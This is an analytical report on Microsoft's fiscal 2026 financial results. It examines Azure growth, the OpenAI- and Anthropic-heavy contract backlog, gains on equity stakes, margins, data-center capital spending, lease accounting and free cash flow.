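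Microsoft also added 31 data centers and a gigawatt of capacity, measured by the electricity the sites can use, in the June quarter. The company says it is on track to roughly double its capacity in two years, or about 41% a year. Azure's revenue grew at almost the same rate in fiscal 2026. That is about what one would expect if supply were limiting sales, although the match is partly coincidence, because the capacity also runs Microsoft's own products and newer chips do more work per watt.

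The link between new capacity and sales is looser from one quarter to the next. Microsoft also added a gigawatt in the March quarter, but Azure's revenue rose much less in that quarter than in the next. A data center that opens in the last week of a quarter adds almost nothing to that quarter's sales.

Azure's growth also depends on how Microsoft divides its chips among Azure customers, Copilot and its own researchers. If Microsoft moved chips from its researchers to Azure, Azure would grow faster even if customer demand stayed the same. Foley points out that Microsoft gave no new figure for how much capacity its own products use.

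Some of Azure's growth may also come from customers paying more for the same computing power. Chips and other components have become more expensive, and Hood told analysts that newer contracts allow Microsoft to reflect this in what it charges. Microsoft does not separate the effects of price and volume.

### Whether shortages inflate demand

A shortage is usually a sign of strong demand, but it can also make demand look stronger than it is. Customers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they need, or to place the same order with several suppliers, which supply-chain researchers call shortage gaming. When supply catches up, they cancel the surplus orders.

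How much over-ordering could affect Azure depends on how customers pay. A company that pays by the token pays only for what it uses, so it gains nothing from ordering extra. A company that reserves chips for three years might well take more than it needs now because it fears finding none later. It pays for them even if they sit idle, so Azure's revenue can include computing power that nobody is using. Microsoft's ability to sell spare capacity at once is good evidence that buyers were waiting, but it doesn't show what they did with it.

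On the July call, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. According to Statementdog's transcript, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, Hood answered that most of the spending goes on chips, which Microsoft can order at fairly short notice. If demand weakened, Microsoft would slow those orders and delay construction. She added that Azure's customers are spread across many industries and countries, and that Microsoft's own applications could use some of the capacity.

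That is a reasonable account of how Microsoft would limit its losses on equipment it has not yet bought. The approach offers less protection for chips already running, and investors cannot tell from it how much of today's demand is precautionary. The best check would be to compare revenue from metered use with revenue from reserved capacity, but Microsoft does not publish that split.

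## The contract backlog and the dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft's contract backlog grew 84% in the year to June 2026, from $368 billion to $678 billion. Hood said on Microsoft's July call that the backlog grew 25% excluding OpenAI, so OpenAI accounted for at least 70% of the increase. The backlog is good evidence that customers expect to need computing power for years, but much of it depends on whether OpenAI, which is losing money, can pay.

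### How a signed commitment becomes revenue

How quickly a commitment moves from the backlog into revenue depends on the type of contract. Suppose a retailer commits to spend $60 million on Azure over three years and pays by use. If it uses $15 million of services in the first year, Microsoft records that much revenue and $45 million stays in the backlog. Microsoft spreads subscription revenue evenly over the contract, so for a three-year Microsoft 365 subscription of the same amount, it would record $20 million a year even if the retailer's staff never opened the software.

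The backlog leaves out some of Azure's future sales because it excludes spending by customers who pay as they go, without a commitment, and any spending above a commitment.

Microsoft has also not yet billed most of the backlog. The backlog includes "unearned revenue", which is what Microsoft has billed for services it still has to provide. For the whole company, including consumer products, unearned revenue was $75.7 billion at the end of June, about 11% of the $684 billion of revenue still to come from signed contracts. Only $14.9 billion of the unearned revenue belonged to Intelligent Cloud, the segment that contains Azure, so Azure customers seem to pay for most of their commitments as they use them.

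Microsoft has to judge how much of each contract to count. Its annual report lists "potential renegotiation of commitments" among the things it considers. Hood said on the January 2026 call that the company reports the backlog "net of reserves", which presumably means it deducts an allowance for commitments customers may not fulfill. Microsoft doesn't publish the size of that deduction.

Microsoft expects about 30% of the backlog, or $203 billion, to become revenue within 12 months. That portion grew 37% over the year, while the portion due later grew 112%. Those rates imply that in June 2025 about 40% of the backlog was due within 12 months. The 37% growth is a better guide to next year's sales than the 84% growth of the whole backlog, because most of the new commitments are for later years. Even the 37% is well above Microsoft Cloud's 27% growth.

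The contracts had an average duration of 2.3 years in June, weighted by value. In January, when the average was about 2.5 years, Moerdler of Bernstein asked how Microsoft could be sure of earning enough from servers that it expects to use for six years. Hood replied that the average combines Microsoft 365 contracts, which often last three years, with longer Azure contracts. She said that Microsoft's contracts for AI chips, including those with some of its largest customers, cover "the entire useful life of the GPU". Microsoft therefore doesn't have to find new customers for old chips as long as the original customers keep paying. For the chips that OpenAI has reserved, the main risk is that OpenAI won't have the money to pay.

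### What OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to buy

Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019 and signed a new agreement in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Under the terms listed by invest24, OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take OpenAI's new computing contracts before any competitor could. The terms also allowed OpenAI to run some products on other companies' clouds but required certain services for software developers to stay on Azure.

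Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again in April 2026. The new terms allow OpenAI to work with AWS, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, which still lists OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, but Azure now has to compete for anything OpenAI buys beyond that commitment.

In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing capacity, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

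Both commitments entered the backlog between October and December 2025, and Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* clearly shows the effect. "Bookings" in the table are new and renewed contracts that business customers signed during the quarter.

| Quarter | Backlog at the end | Growth in bookings on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | $368 billion | 37% |
| July–September 2025 | $392 billion | 112% |
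| October–December 2025 | $625 billion | 230% |
| January–March 2026 | $627 billion | −4% |
| April–June 2026 | $678 billion | 10% |

The two commitments totaled $280 billion, but the backlog rose by only $233 billion that quarter, partly because customers used up parts of older contracts. Microsoft's reserves may explain some of the remaining gap.

Bookings growth went from 230% to −4% in one quarter because of a few very large contracts, and Hood has warned that the backlog's growth rate will also be volatile. The December 2025 jump will soon be part of the year-earlier figure, so if the backlog stayed at $678 billion until the end of December 2026, its growth rate would fall from 84% to 8% with no loss of customers. That fall would not mean demand had collapsed, just as the 84% does not mean demand is booming across all customers.

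### OpenAI's share of the backlog

Microsoft did not give OpenAI's share of the backlog in July, but its figures imply a minimum. The whole backlog was $368 billion a year earlier. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, growth of 25% would bring other customers' contracts to only $460 billion. That leaves at least $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the total.

The true share must be higher, because OpenAI already had contracts with Microsoft in June 2025. Bookings for the June 2026 quarter grew 18% without OpenAI but only 10% with it, which is possible only if OpenAI had signed commitments in the same quarter of 2025.

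In January, Microsoft said that OpenAI made up about 45% of its $625 billion backlog, or roughly $281 billion. If OpenAI used about $15 billion of services in the six months to the end of June and signed no large contracts, it had around $266 billion left, or 39% of the backlog at that point. This fits the 25% growth figure if OpenAI's contracts were worth a plausible $38 billion or so in June 2025. Two-fifths is therefore a fair estimate of OpenAI's share in June 2026.

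OpenAI's share probably fell after December because other customers signed more. The backlog rose by $51 billion in the June quarter, and Hood said all of this growth came from outside the frontier model companies. That is encouraging, although customers normally sign the most multi-year contracts in that quarter.

The 25% growth rate excludes OpenAI but includes Anthropic's $30 billion commitment, which did not exist a year earlier. Without that commitment, the rate falls to about 16% or 17%, or closer to 19% if Anthropic had already used $10 billion of it by June. The backlog from Microsoft's other business customers therefore grew about as fast as the company's revenue. That is healthy growth for a business of this size, but far below 84%.

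Hood's answers to analysts changed as OpenAI's share of the backlog grew. In October 2025 she answered a question about concentration by saying that the backlog "covers customers of all sizes", as Millward reported. The total did not yet include OpenAI's $250 billion. In January, when Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies asked about OpenAI's 45% share, she pointed to the other 55%, worth roughly $350 billion. Her point about the breadth of Microsoft's business is fair, but it doesn't reduce the risk on OpenAI's $281 billion.

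### How much revenue the AI developers supply

Microsoft's revenue depends much less on these companies than its backlog does. Hood said that "nearly 90%" of Microsoft Cloud's $214 billion in fiscal 2026 revenue came from customers other than frontier model companies, so frontier model companies supplied somewhat over $21 billion. If nearly all of that was for Azure, they provided about a fifth of Azure's revenue. This is an estimate because Microsoft doesn't publish the exact percentage or the split between Azure and other products.

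The figure for OpenAI alone is firmer because Microsoft, which owns about 25% of OpenAI, classes it as a "related party" under accounting rules and has to disclose their dealings in its annual report. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026, or 7% of its total. That includes OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, so OpenAI spent less than $24.1 billion on Azure.

The $24.1 billion equals 11% of Microsoft Cloud's revenue, which is nearly all of the share that Hood's "nearly 90%" leaves for frontier model companies. Either Anthropic and the others bought relatively little, or Microsoft records some of OpenAI's payments outside Microsoft Cloud. Either way, frontier model companies probably supplied between a fifth and a quarter of Azure's revenue.

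OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue is far larger. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* puts it at about 70%. The $37 billion AI run rate that Microsoft announced in April is consistent with that estimate. If AI revenue grew steadily at 123% a year, it came to about $34 billion in fiscal 2026, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion is about 70% of that. This assumes that Microsoft counts the revenue-sharing payments as AI revenue.

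That would leave only about $10 billion for Copilot seats, Foundry, GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's sales to every other AI developer. The AI run rate is therefore weak evidence that ordinary businesses are buying a lot of AI from Microsoft. Some buy it indirectly, because OpenAI uses Azure to serve its own customers. But OpenAI also uses computing power to develop new models, which no customer pays for directly.

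OpenAI's share of Microsoft's revenue seems to have risen since June. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), compared with an average of $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026. If the $10 billion figure is right, OpenAI supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter and up to 30% of Azure's, depending on how much of the money was for computing.

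### The charge of circular financing

Critics call these deals circular because a supplier invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, and the supplier reports the spending as revenue. Newsquawk argues that Microsoft has financed part of its own AI sales, since OpenAI is both its largest AI customer and one of its investments.

This could mislead investors. Suppose Microsoft invests $5 billion in a startup, which spends it all on Azure services that cost Microsoft $3 billion to provide. Microsoft reports $5 billion of revenue, all of it money it had invested, and $2 billion of operating profit. It doesn't record the investment as an expense, because it received shares in return, yet it has $3 billion less cash than when it started. The shares may be worth far more than $3 billion if the startup succeeds, but Microsoft has to write them off if it fails.

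Most of the money OpenAI and Anthropic pay Microsoft must come from sources other than Microsoft's investments in them. Microsoft has promised OpenAI $13.0 billion in total and had paid $11.9 billion of it by the end of June. Even if OpenAI had saved all of that and spent it on Azure in fiscal 2026, it would have covered only half of what Microsoft recorded from OpenAI that year. The remaining $1.1 billion would cover less than three weeks at the same rate. Microsoft's maximum investment in Anthropic is a sixth of Anthropic's Azure commitment.

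Another defense is that both companies have large and growing sales to outside customers. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic's revenue from July to September was about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That is more than half the value of Anthropic's Azure commitment, so circular financing can't explain much of its spending.

The defense is weaker for OpenAI. The same comparison implies that OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was about $10 billion, roughly what dasTECHNO reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft. OpenAI's sales would have covered that bill and left almost nothing for other costs, such as staff and other cloud providers. Investors, mostly other than Microsoft, had to cover those. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI therefore isn't strictly circular, but it depends on those investors' willingness to keep funding losses. That dependence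 is a more serious concern than Microsoft's own $13 billion.

### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can pay

Anthropic looks able to meet its commitment. Its November 2026 share offering raised $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That is more than two and a half times what it agreed to spend on Azure, although it has other suppliers to pay. Its operating losses since its founding total less than the $13.5 billion that OpenAI lost in the latest quarter. By December 4, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above the offer price, so it could probably raise more if it needed to.

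| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Azure commitment | $250 billion | $30 billion |
| Microsoft's investment | $11.9 billion paid of $13.0 billion | up to $5 billion |
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | about $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Azure commitment as a multiple of that revenue over a full year | about 6 | about 0.4 |
| Latest fundraising | seeking $20 billion | raised $81 billion |

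OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it is a private company and most of its figures come from leaks. Its annual revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. In October the company had expected to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year.

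Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting problem. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, before customers reacted coolly to its November model, GPT-6.2. A better model could restart growth. OpenAI told Forlini that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, and it announced on December 2 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. But OpenAI wouldn't explain how it calculates its run rate, which Landymore describes as partly a projection of how much customers will use its products. If so, actual revenue could be lower.

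OpenAI's cash matters more for its bills over the next year or two. The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. 虎嗅网 says the 2026 figure is 80% higher than OpenAI forecast at the start of the year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that were cash, it would last more than three years at the 2027 rate. The cash-burn forecasts should already include OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

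The $130 billion may include assets OpenAI can't easily spend, and the 2027 forecast presumably depends on revenue growth. New money is also becoming harder to raise. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and lowered its proposed valuation. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion. It plans to go public in 2027, and slower growth would reduce what investors are willing to pay.

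OpenAI showed no obvious sign of paying late in June. It owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of the month, about 7% of what all customers owed, which matches its share of Microsoft's revenue. If that balance grew much faster than OpenAI's purchases, it would be an early warning.

Paying for the whole contract would be much harder. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take six to seven years to use up the estimated $266 billion it had left in June, and would spend $40 billion a year, or 80% of its current revenue run rate. For that spending to fall to 30% of revenue, OpenAI would need to bring in about $133 billion a year, more than two and a half times what it does now. That is possible for a company whose quarterly revenue recently grew by half, but Microsoft's backlog already depends on growth like that.

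### If OpenAI paid less

OpenAI and Microsoft would probably renegotiate before OpenAI stopped paying. They have already revised their agreement twice since October 2025, and Microsoft would reduce the value of its 25% stake if it pushed OpenAI into a crisis. One likely compromise would give OpenAI more years to spend the same amount, which would leave the total backlog unchanged but delay Microsoft's revenue. Investors would see a smaller share of the backlog due within 12 months and a longer average duration.

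Microsoft could also rent OpenAI's chips to someone else. While demand exceeds capacity, it should find other customers fairly quickly, though perhaps at lower prices. How well this works depends on why OpenAI is struggling. If OpenAI is losing customers to Anthropic, total demand for computing holds up, and Anthropic may want the chips. If it is losing them to Google, much of the work will move to Google's own data centers. The reports from December mostly describe this kind of competition.

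Microsoft would have a much bigger problem if customers everywhere cut their spending on AI, or if investors stopped funding AI companies' losses. OpenAI would then have trouble paying just as other customers needed less computing power, so Microsoft would have few buyers for the capacity it had built for OpenAI.

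## How much of the profit came from running the business

Microsoft's net income rose 31% in the June 2026 quarter, but about half of the increase came from changes in the value of its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Operating income, which leaves those stakes out, rose 18%.

### From operating income to net income

Net income is operating income plus "other income" (mainly interest and investment gains or losses), minus tax. The income statement Microsoft published in July lists each of these amounts.

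| | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $34.32 billion | $40.60 billion | +$6.28 billion |
| Other income | −$1.71 billion | +$3.44 billion | +$5.15 billion |
| Income tax | −$5.38 billion | −$8.28 billion | −$2.90 billion |
| Net income | $27.23 billion | $35.77 billion | +$8.53 billion |

Other income increased nearly as much as operating income, mostly because of the two stakes. The OpenAI stake reduced net income by $1.58 billion in the 2025 quarter and added $0.48 billion a year later, a difference of $2.06 billion.

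Microsoft's gain on Anthropic was $3.2 billion before tax. Axios put its effect at 33 cents a share, or about $2.46 billion across 7.44 billion shares. Net income is measured after tax, so $2.46 billion is the figure to compare with it. Dividing the full $3.2 billion by the number of shares gives 43 cents, which overstates the effect.

Together, the stakes account for about $4.5 billion of the $8.53 billion rise, or 53%. Without them, net income would have grown from $28.8 billion to about $32.8 billion, or 14%.

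That is slower than the 18% growth in operating income, partly because Microsoft's tax rose from 16.5% to 18.8% of pre-tax income. At the earlier rate, its tax bill would have been about $1 billion lower. Interest expense also contributed, rising from $2.4 billion to $3.1 billion over the fiscal year, mainly because of finance leases. Hood said on the July call that other income excluding OpenAI was $2.8 billion, so without the Anthropic gain it would have been about −$0.4 billion.

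### How the stakes reach the profit figure

Microsoft accounts for the two companies differently because it owns much more of OpenAI, about 25%. US accounting rules generally presume that an investor with 20% or more of a company can influence how it is run. Such an investor normally uses the "equity method", which records its share of the company's profits and losses and ignores the market value of the shares.

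Microsoft uses a version of the method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. At the end of each period, Microsoft works out what it would receive if OpenAI closed and paid out its net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) at the values in its accounts. The change since the previous period is Microsoft's gain or loss.

Suppose a startup has net assets of $10 billion and Microsoft is entitled to 30% of them, or $3 billion. If the startup then loses $2 billion, Microsoft's claim falls to $2.4 billion and Microsoft records a loss of $0.6 billion. New investors then put in $12 billion, which raises the startup's net assets to $20 billion and reduces Microsoft's share to 25%. Microsoft's claim is now worth $5 billion, so it records a gain of $2.6 billion, even though it has sold nothing and received no cash.

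According to Microsoft's July annual report, most of its $6.5 billion pre-tax gain on OpenAI in fiscal 2026 came from the October 2025 reorganization, which reduced Microsoft's percentage stake. Accountants call this a dilution gain. It arises because new investors in OpenAI paid much more for each share than its value in the company's accounts.

A dilution gain can hide the startup's losses. From July to September 2026, Microsoft recorded a small gain on OpenAI even though OpenAI lost $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, presumably because gains from new funding offset Microsoft's share of the loss. Microsoft can also record its share up to three months late, so the two companies' figures may not cover the same period.

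Under the equity method, Microsoft doesn't raise the value of its OpenAI stake to match OpenAI's latest funding round, though a higher share price in a round does produce a larger dilution gain. Some critics say Microsoft does mark up the stake. om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) argues that it therefore gains from the investment as well as from the cloud revenue it brings. Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments at a combined $12.0 billion at the end of June. Even if OpenAI made up the whole amount, a 25% stake at that value would imply that OpenAI was worth $48 billion, less than its current annual revenue run rate. A full markup would have made Microsoft's reported profit far higher.

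Microsoft seems to have accounted for its Anthropic stake in a way closer to the method om.co describes. Microsoft keeps small stakes in private companies at cost until someone pays a different price for the same or similar shares, and then adjusts to that price. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion during the June quarter, and described Microsoft's $3.2 billion gain as unrealized. Ignoring dilution, shares worth about $2 billion at the old valuation would have gained roughly $3.2 billion.

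Anthropic's November 2026 share offering should make these gains and losses more frequent. Microsoft normally values listed shares at their market price, so Anthropic's share price can now raise or lower Microsoft's profit every quarter.

### Why adjusted profit still includes Anthropic

Microsoft says that excluding OpenAI from its non-GAAP profit helps investors understand its performance and business trends. The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic, because a rise in that company's valuation isn't evidence of how well Microsoft sells software or computing. Microsoft gave no reason for treating the two differently, although it disclosed the Anthropic gain near the top of its press release.

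One possible explanation is that OpenAI has affected Microsoft's profit repeatedly, while the June quarter's Anthropic gain was unusual. The OpenAI adjustment can raise or lower Microsoft's profit growth. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported net income growth of 12% under GAAP and 22% after adjustment. In January, Microsoft (2026) reported 60% under GAAP and 23% after adjustment, because the adjustment removed the large gain from OpenAI's reorganization.

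| Quarter | OpenAI's effect on net income | Operating income growth | GAAP net income growth | Non-GAAP net income growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | −$3.1 billion | 24% | 12% | 22% |
| October–December 2025 | about +$7.6 billion | 21% | 60% | 23% |
| January–March 2026 | −$0.01 billion | about 20% | 23% | 20% |
| April–June 2026 | +$0.5 billion | 18% | 31% | 22% |
| July–September 2026 | +$0.2 billion | 21% | 32% | 18% |

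Growth in GAAP net income ranged from 12% to 60% over these five quarters, while growth in operating income stayed between 18% and 24%. A gain or loss on OpenAI affects net income growth twice, once when it occurs and again a year later. Microsoft's October 2026 results show 32% growth in GAAP net income mainly because the year-earlier quarter included a $3.1 billion loss on OpenAI.

Because of the Anthropic gain, the June 2026 quarter is the only one of the five in which both GAAP and non-GAAP net income clearly grew faster than operating income. Without that gain, net income grew 14%, less than non-GAAP net income grew in any of the other four quarters.

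Some news reports got these adjustments wrong. The reported earnings per share of $4.81 already included Microsoft's OpenAI stake, and removing it gives $4.74, but Axios wrote that including the stake would have lowered the figure by 7 cents. SiliconANGLE described the $4.74 as earnings before costs such as stock compensation. Many technology companies leave those costs out of their adjusted profit, but Microsoft doesn't, so its $3.1 billion of stock compensation reduced both figures.

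Gains on the Anthropic and OpenAI stakes raised the full year's earnings per share, as Fortune (2026) noted. Before tax, the gains were $3.2 billion on Anthropic and $6.5 billion on OpenAI. Fortune's figure of nearly $5 billion for OpenAI is after tax, so it isn't comparable with the pre-tax $3.2 billion it gives for Anthropic.

### Earnings per share without the one-off items

The one-off items that together added 27 cents to earnings per share were the Anthropic gain, lower-than-expected costs for a voluntary retirement program, and severance and write-downs at Xbox. A write-down, or impairment, is an expense a company records when it decides an asset is worth less than its accounts show.

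The Anthropic gain alone added 33 cents a share, so the other items together must have subtracted about 6 cents. The unplanned Xbox costs therefore exceeded the savings on the retirement program by roughly $450 million after tax.

| Earnings per share | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 | Growth | Above the $4.24 forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAP | $3.65 | $4.81 | 32% | $0.57 |
| Without OpenAI (non-GAAP) | $3.86 | $4.74 | 23% | $0.50 |
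| Without OpenAI or the 27 cents | $3.86 | $4.47 | 16% | $0.23 |
| Without OpenAI or the Anthropic gain | $3.86 | $4.41 | 14% | $0.17 |

The $4.47 figure is the best one to compare with analysts' forecasts, because the analysts had Microsoft's April guidance but could not have known about the later items. By that measure, Microsoft beat the $4.24 forecast by about 5%. Using the GAAP figure instead, as Huamani did, makes Microsoft appear to have beaten the forecast by two and a half times as much.

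The 16% growth rate is less reliable. The 27 cents is the difference between the quarter's results and Microsoft's own plan, which already included some spending on the retirement program. Subtracting it therefore leaves the program's planned cost in the earnings figure, although that cost was also unusual. The June 2025 figure still includes any one-off items from that quarter, apart from OpenAI. Sixteen percent is therefore a rough estimate of growth in underlying earnings per share, and the true rate may be somewhat higher.

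### What happened to margins

Operating income excludes gains and losses on Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, but it includes whatever Microsoft earns from selling them computing power. Xbox write-downs and severance also reduced operating income, which would otherwise have grown a little more than 18%.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing services, which include running data centers. Microsoft's fell from 68.6% to 67.2% because these costs rose 23% while revenue rose 18%. Operating margin is the share left after also subtracting research, marketing and administration costs.

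| Segment | Gross margin, 2025 | Gross margin, 2026 | Operating margin, 2025 | Operating margin, 2026 | Change in operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Cloud | 60.4% | 57.1% | 40.6% | 40.6% | +$3.8 billion |
| Productivity and Business Processes | 81.8% | 81.5% | 57.4% | 57.9% | +$2.9 billion |
| More Personal Computing | 54.4% | 56.0% | 23.7% | 21.4% | −$0.4 billion |
| Microsoft | 68.6% | 67.2% | 44.9% | 45.1% | +$6.3 billion |

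(All figures are for the April–June quarter.)

The pressure on gross margin was greatest in Intelligent Cloud, where direct costs rose 42% and revenue rose 32%. Each additional dollar of revenue added about 47 cents of gross profit, compared with an average of 60 cents per dollar a year earlier. The segment's gross profit still grew 24%.

Hood said on the July call that margins fell partly because Azure, which has lower margins than the server software in the same segment, made up more of the segment's sales. Microsoft was also adding AI equipment ahead of demand, and programmers were using GitHub Copilot more. Efficiency gains in Azure offset part of the decline, and she said margins improved during the quarter once GitHub Copilot customers began paying by use.

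The shift toward Azure probably explains only part of the decline in the segment's gross margin. Azure's share of the segment's revenue rose from about 69% to 75%. If Azure's gross margin had been 50% in both years, and the margin on the rest of the segment had stayed the same, the shift would have lowered the segment's margin by about 2 percentage points. The actual fall was 3.3 points. The shift could account for all of that only if everything else in the segment had cost almost nothing to provide, so margins on some services have probably fallen too. Microsoft doesn't publish enough to tell whether the main cause was AI computing on Azure, GitHub Copilot or something else.

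Productivity and Business Processes, the segment that contains Microsoft 365, supplied 54% of Microsoft's operating income, and Intelligent Cloud supplied 39%. Microsoft's profit therefore still depends heavily on office software. More Copilot use lowered the gross margin in Productivity and Business Processes only slightly. Hood attributed the higher gross margin in More Personal Computing to smaller accounting charges from Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision, so it had little to do with AI.

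### How Microsoft kept its operating margin near 45%

Microsoft offset the lower gross margin by increasing operating expenses more slowly than revenue. These expenses, which cover research, marketing and administration, grew 10% but fell as a share of revenue, from 23.7% to 22.1%. That drop of 1.6 percentage points slightly exceeded the 1.4-point fall in gross margin. If operating expenses had grown as fast as revenue, operating income would have risen 14%, and the operating margin would have been 43.5%.

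Most of the saving came from sales and marketing, where spending rose only 4%. Research and development spending rose 13%. Microsoft also had 2% fewer employees than a year earlier, so revenue per employee rose by about a fifth.

Gross margin leaves out some of Microsoft's AI costs, such as the computing power it uses to train its own models, because they count as research spending. If Microsoft moved chips from its researchers to Azure customers, the cost of those chips would move from research spending to direct costs. Gross margin could fall even though Microsoft was spending no more on chips and was earning more from them. Operating margin is a better measure here because it includes both kinds of cost.

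Over the fiscal year, gross margin fell by 0.9 points, but operating expenses fell by 2.0 points as a share of revenue, so the operating margin rose from 45.6% to 46.8%. This offset was weaker in the June quarter, when the operating margin rose by only 0.2 points, partly because of severance and the Xbox write-downs.

Microsoft can't cut these expenses indefinitely, and depreciation on the equipment it has already bought will add to its costs. In July, Hood forecast that operating expenses would grow by a mid- to high-single-digit percentage in fiscal 2027 and that the full-year operating margin would fall by less than one percentage point.

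## What Microsoft spent on data centers and what cash was left

Microsoft's operations produced 34% more cash in fiscal 2026 than the year before, but its spending on property and equipment rose 80%. Free cash flow therefore fell 6%, to $67.0 billion, while net income rose 31%. Microsoft has also signed leases and orders worth hundreds of billions of dollars that its capital expenditures don't yet include.

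### What the $41 billion bought

Hood said on Microsoft's July call that about two thirds of the June quarter's $41 billion of capital expenditures, or roughly $27 billion, went to short-lived assets, mainly AI chips and ordinary processors. The other $14 billion or so went to long-lived assets such as buildings, and included the $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites.

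The $41 billion includes more than AI spending. Hood said customers increasingly build products that need both AI chips and ordinary processors, and Microsoft doesn't publish the split. Higher component prices also raised the total, so Microsoft's computing capacity probably grew less than its spending.

The servers, network equipment and software that Microsoft owned in June 2026 had cost $215.9 billion, up 63% from a year earlier, according to its annual report. Its buildings had cost $182.7 billion, up 33%. In June 2025, the buildings had cost slightly more than the equipment. This shift affects the payback calculation because chips wear out or become outdated much sooner than buildings.

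Microsoft paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment during the quarter. Finance leases explain most of the difference between that figure and the $41 billion in capital expenditures. When a finance lease begins, Microsoft adds its whole value to capital expenditures, although it will pay the rent over many years. Without the $5.6 billion in finance leases, capital expenditures were $35.4 billion. The remaining $0.4 billion difference comes from timing and rounding, since Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in a later one.

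### Why the 2026 forecast fell by $15 billion

In April, Microsoft expected capital expenditures of about $190 billion for calendar 2026. In July it lowered the figure to about $175 billion because it now assumes a longer useful life for its buildings. Hood said that the company's investment plans had not changed.

Under US accounting rules, a lease normally counts as a finance lease if it covers the major part of the building's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least 75%. When Microsoft assumed that a new data center would last 15 years, a lease of about 11 years or more met that threshold. Now that it assumes 25 years, a lease has to run for almost 19 years to meet it.

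Suppose Microsoft rents a new data center for 15 years at $100 million a year. Under the old assumption, the lease covered the building's entire life, so it was a finance lease. Microsoft would have added the present value of the payments to capital expenditures when the lease began. That is about $1.07 billion at 4.5%, the average interest rate on Microsoft's finance leases. Under the new assumption, the same lease, at the same rent, covers 60% of the building's life. Unless it meets another test for a finance lease, such as payments worth nearly the full value of the building, it becomes an operating lease and adds nothing to capital expenditures.

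Many future leases could switch in this way. Microsoft's existing finance leases have an average of 13 years left, which is above the old threshold and below the new one.

Hood expected the longer useful life to add very little to operating income in fiscal 2027. The accounting change makes Microsoft's capital expenditures look smaller but will gradually make its free cash flow look slightly worse. All the rent on an operating lease comes out of cash from operations, so it reduces free cash flow. With a finance lease, only the interest does, because companies report the rest of the payment as debt repayment. In the first year of the example, a finance lease would reduce free cash flow by about $48 million and an operating lease by the full $100 million.

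### How news reports described the change

Microsoft's spending forecast fell from $190 billion to $175 billion because $15 billion moved to a different accounting category, according to the trade publication BTW Media. Microsoft did not cut its spending, and it still plans to construct the same buildings.

*Microsoft cloud forecast beats estimates as cash keeps flowing from AI* (Sophia, Nellis and Soni, 2026) also reported that spending plans were unchanged. It said Microsoft would spread its data center leases over 25 years instead of 15, but the 25 years is the assumed life of the buildings, and the leases are no longer than before. The article also compared Microsoft's spending forecast of $50 billion for July to September with analysts' estimate of $56.02 billion. Microsoft's figure already reflected the accounting change and the analysts' estimate presumably didn't, so the gap is not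 good evidence that Microsoft planned to invest less than analysts expected.

Extending data center lifespans doesn't reduce what Microsoft pays builders, landlords or chip makers, although the PYMNTS headline *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* suggests that the change makes data centers cheaper.

The Chinese financial news service 智通财经 made the opposite mistake in October. The headline of its *微软(MSFT.US)终于动用债券市场* (2026) said that Microsoft was raising its AI capital spending again, but the article gave a 2026 plan of $170 billion, down from July's $175 billion. Microsoft had reduced the forecast that week because suppliers were late delivering some rented computing capacity. Neither this delay nor the accounting change in July was a decision to build less.

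### Free cash flow

The cash flow statements in Microsoft's July press release and its annual report give the figures for the calculation.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | April–June 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $118.5 billion | $136.2 billion | $182.9 billion | $42.6 billion | $55.4 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $44.5 billion | $64.6 billion | $115.9 billion | $17.1 billion | $35.8 billion |
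| Free cash flow | $74.1 billion | $71.6 billion | $67.0 billion | $25.6 billion | $19.6 billion |
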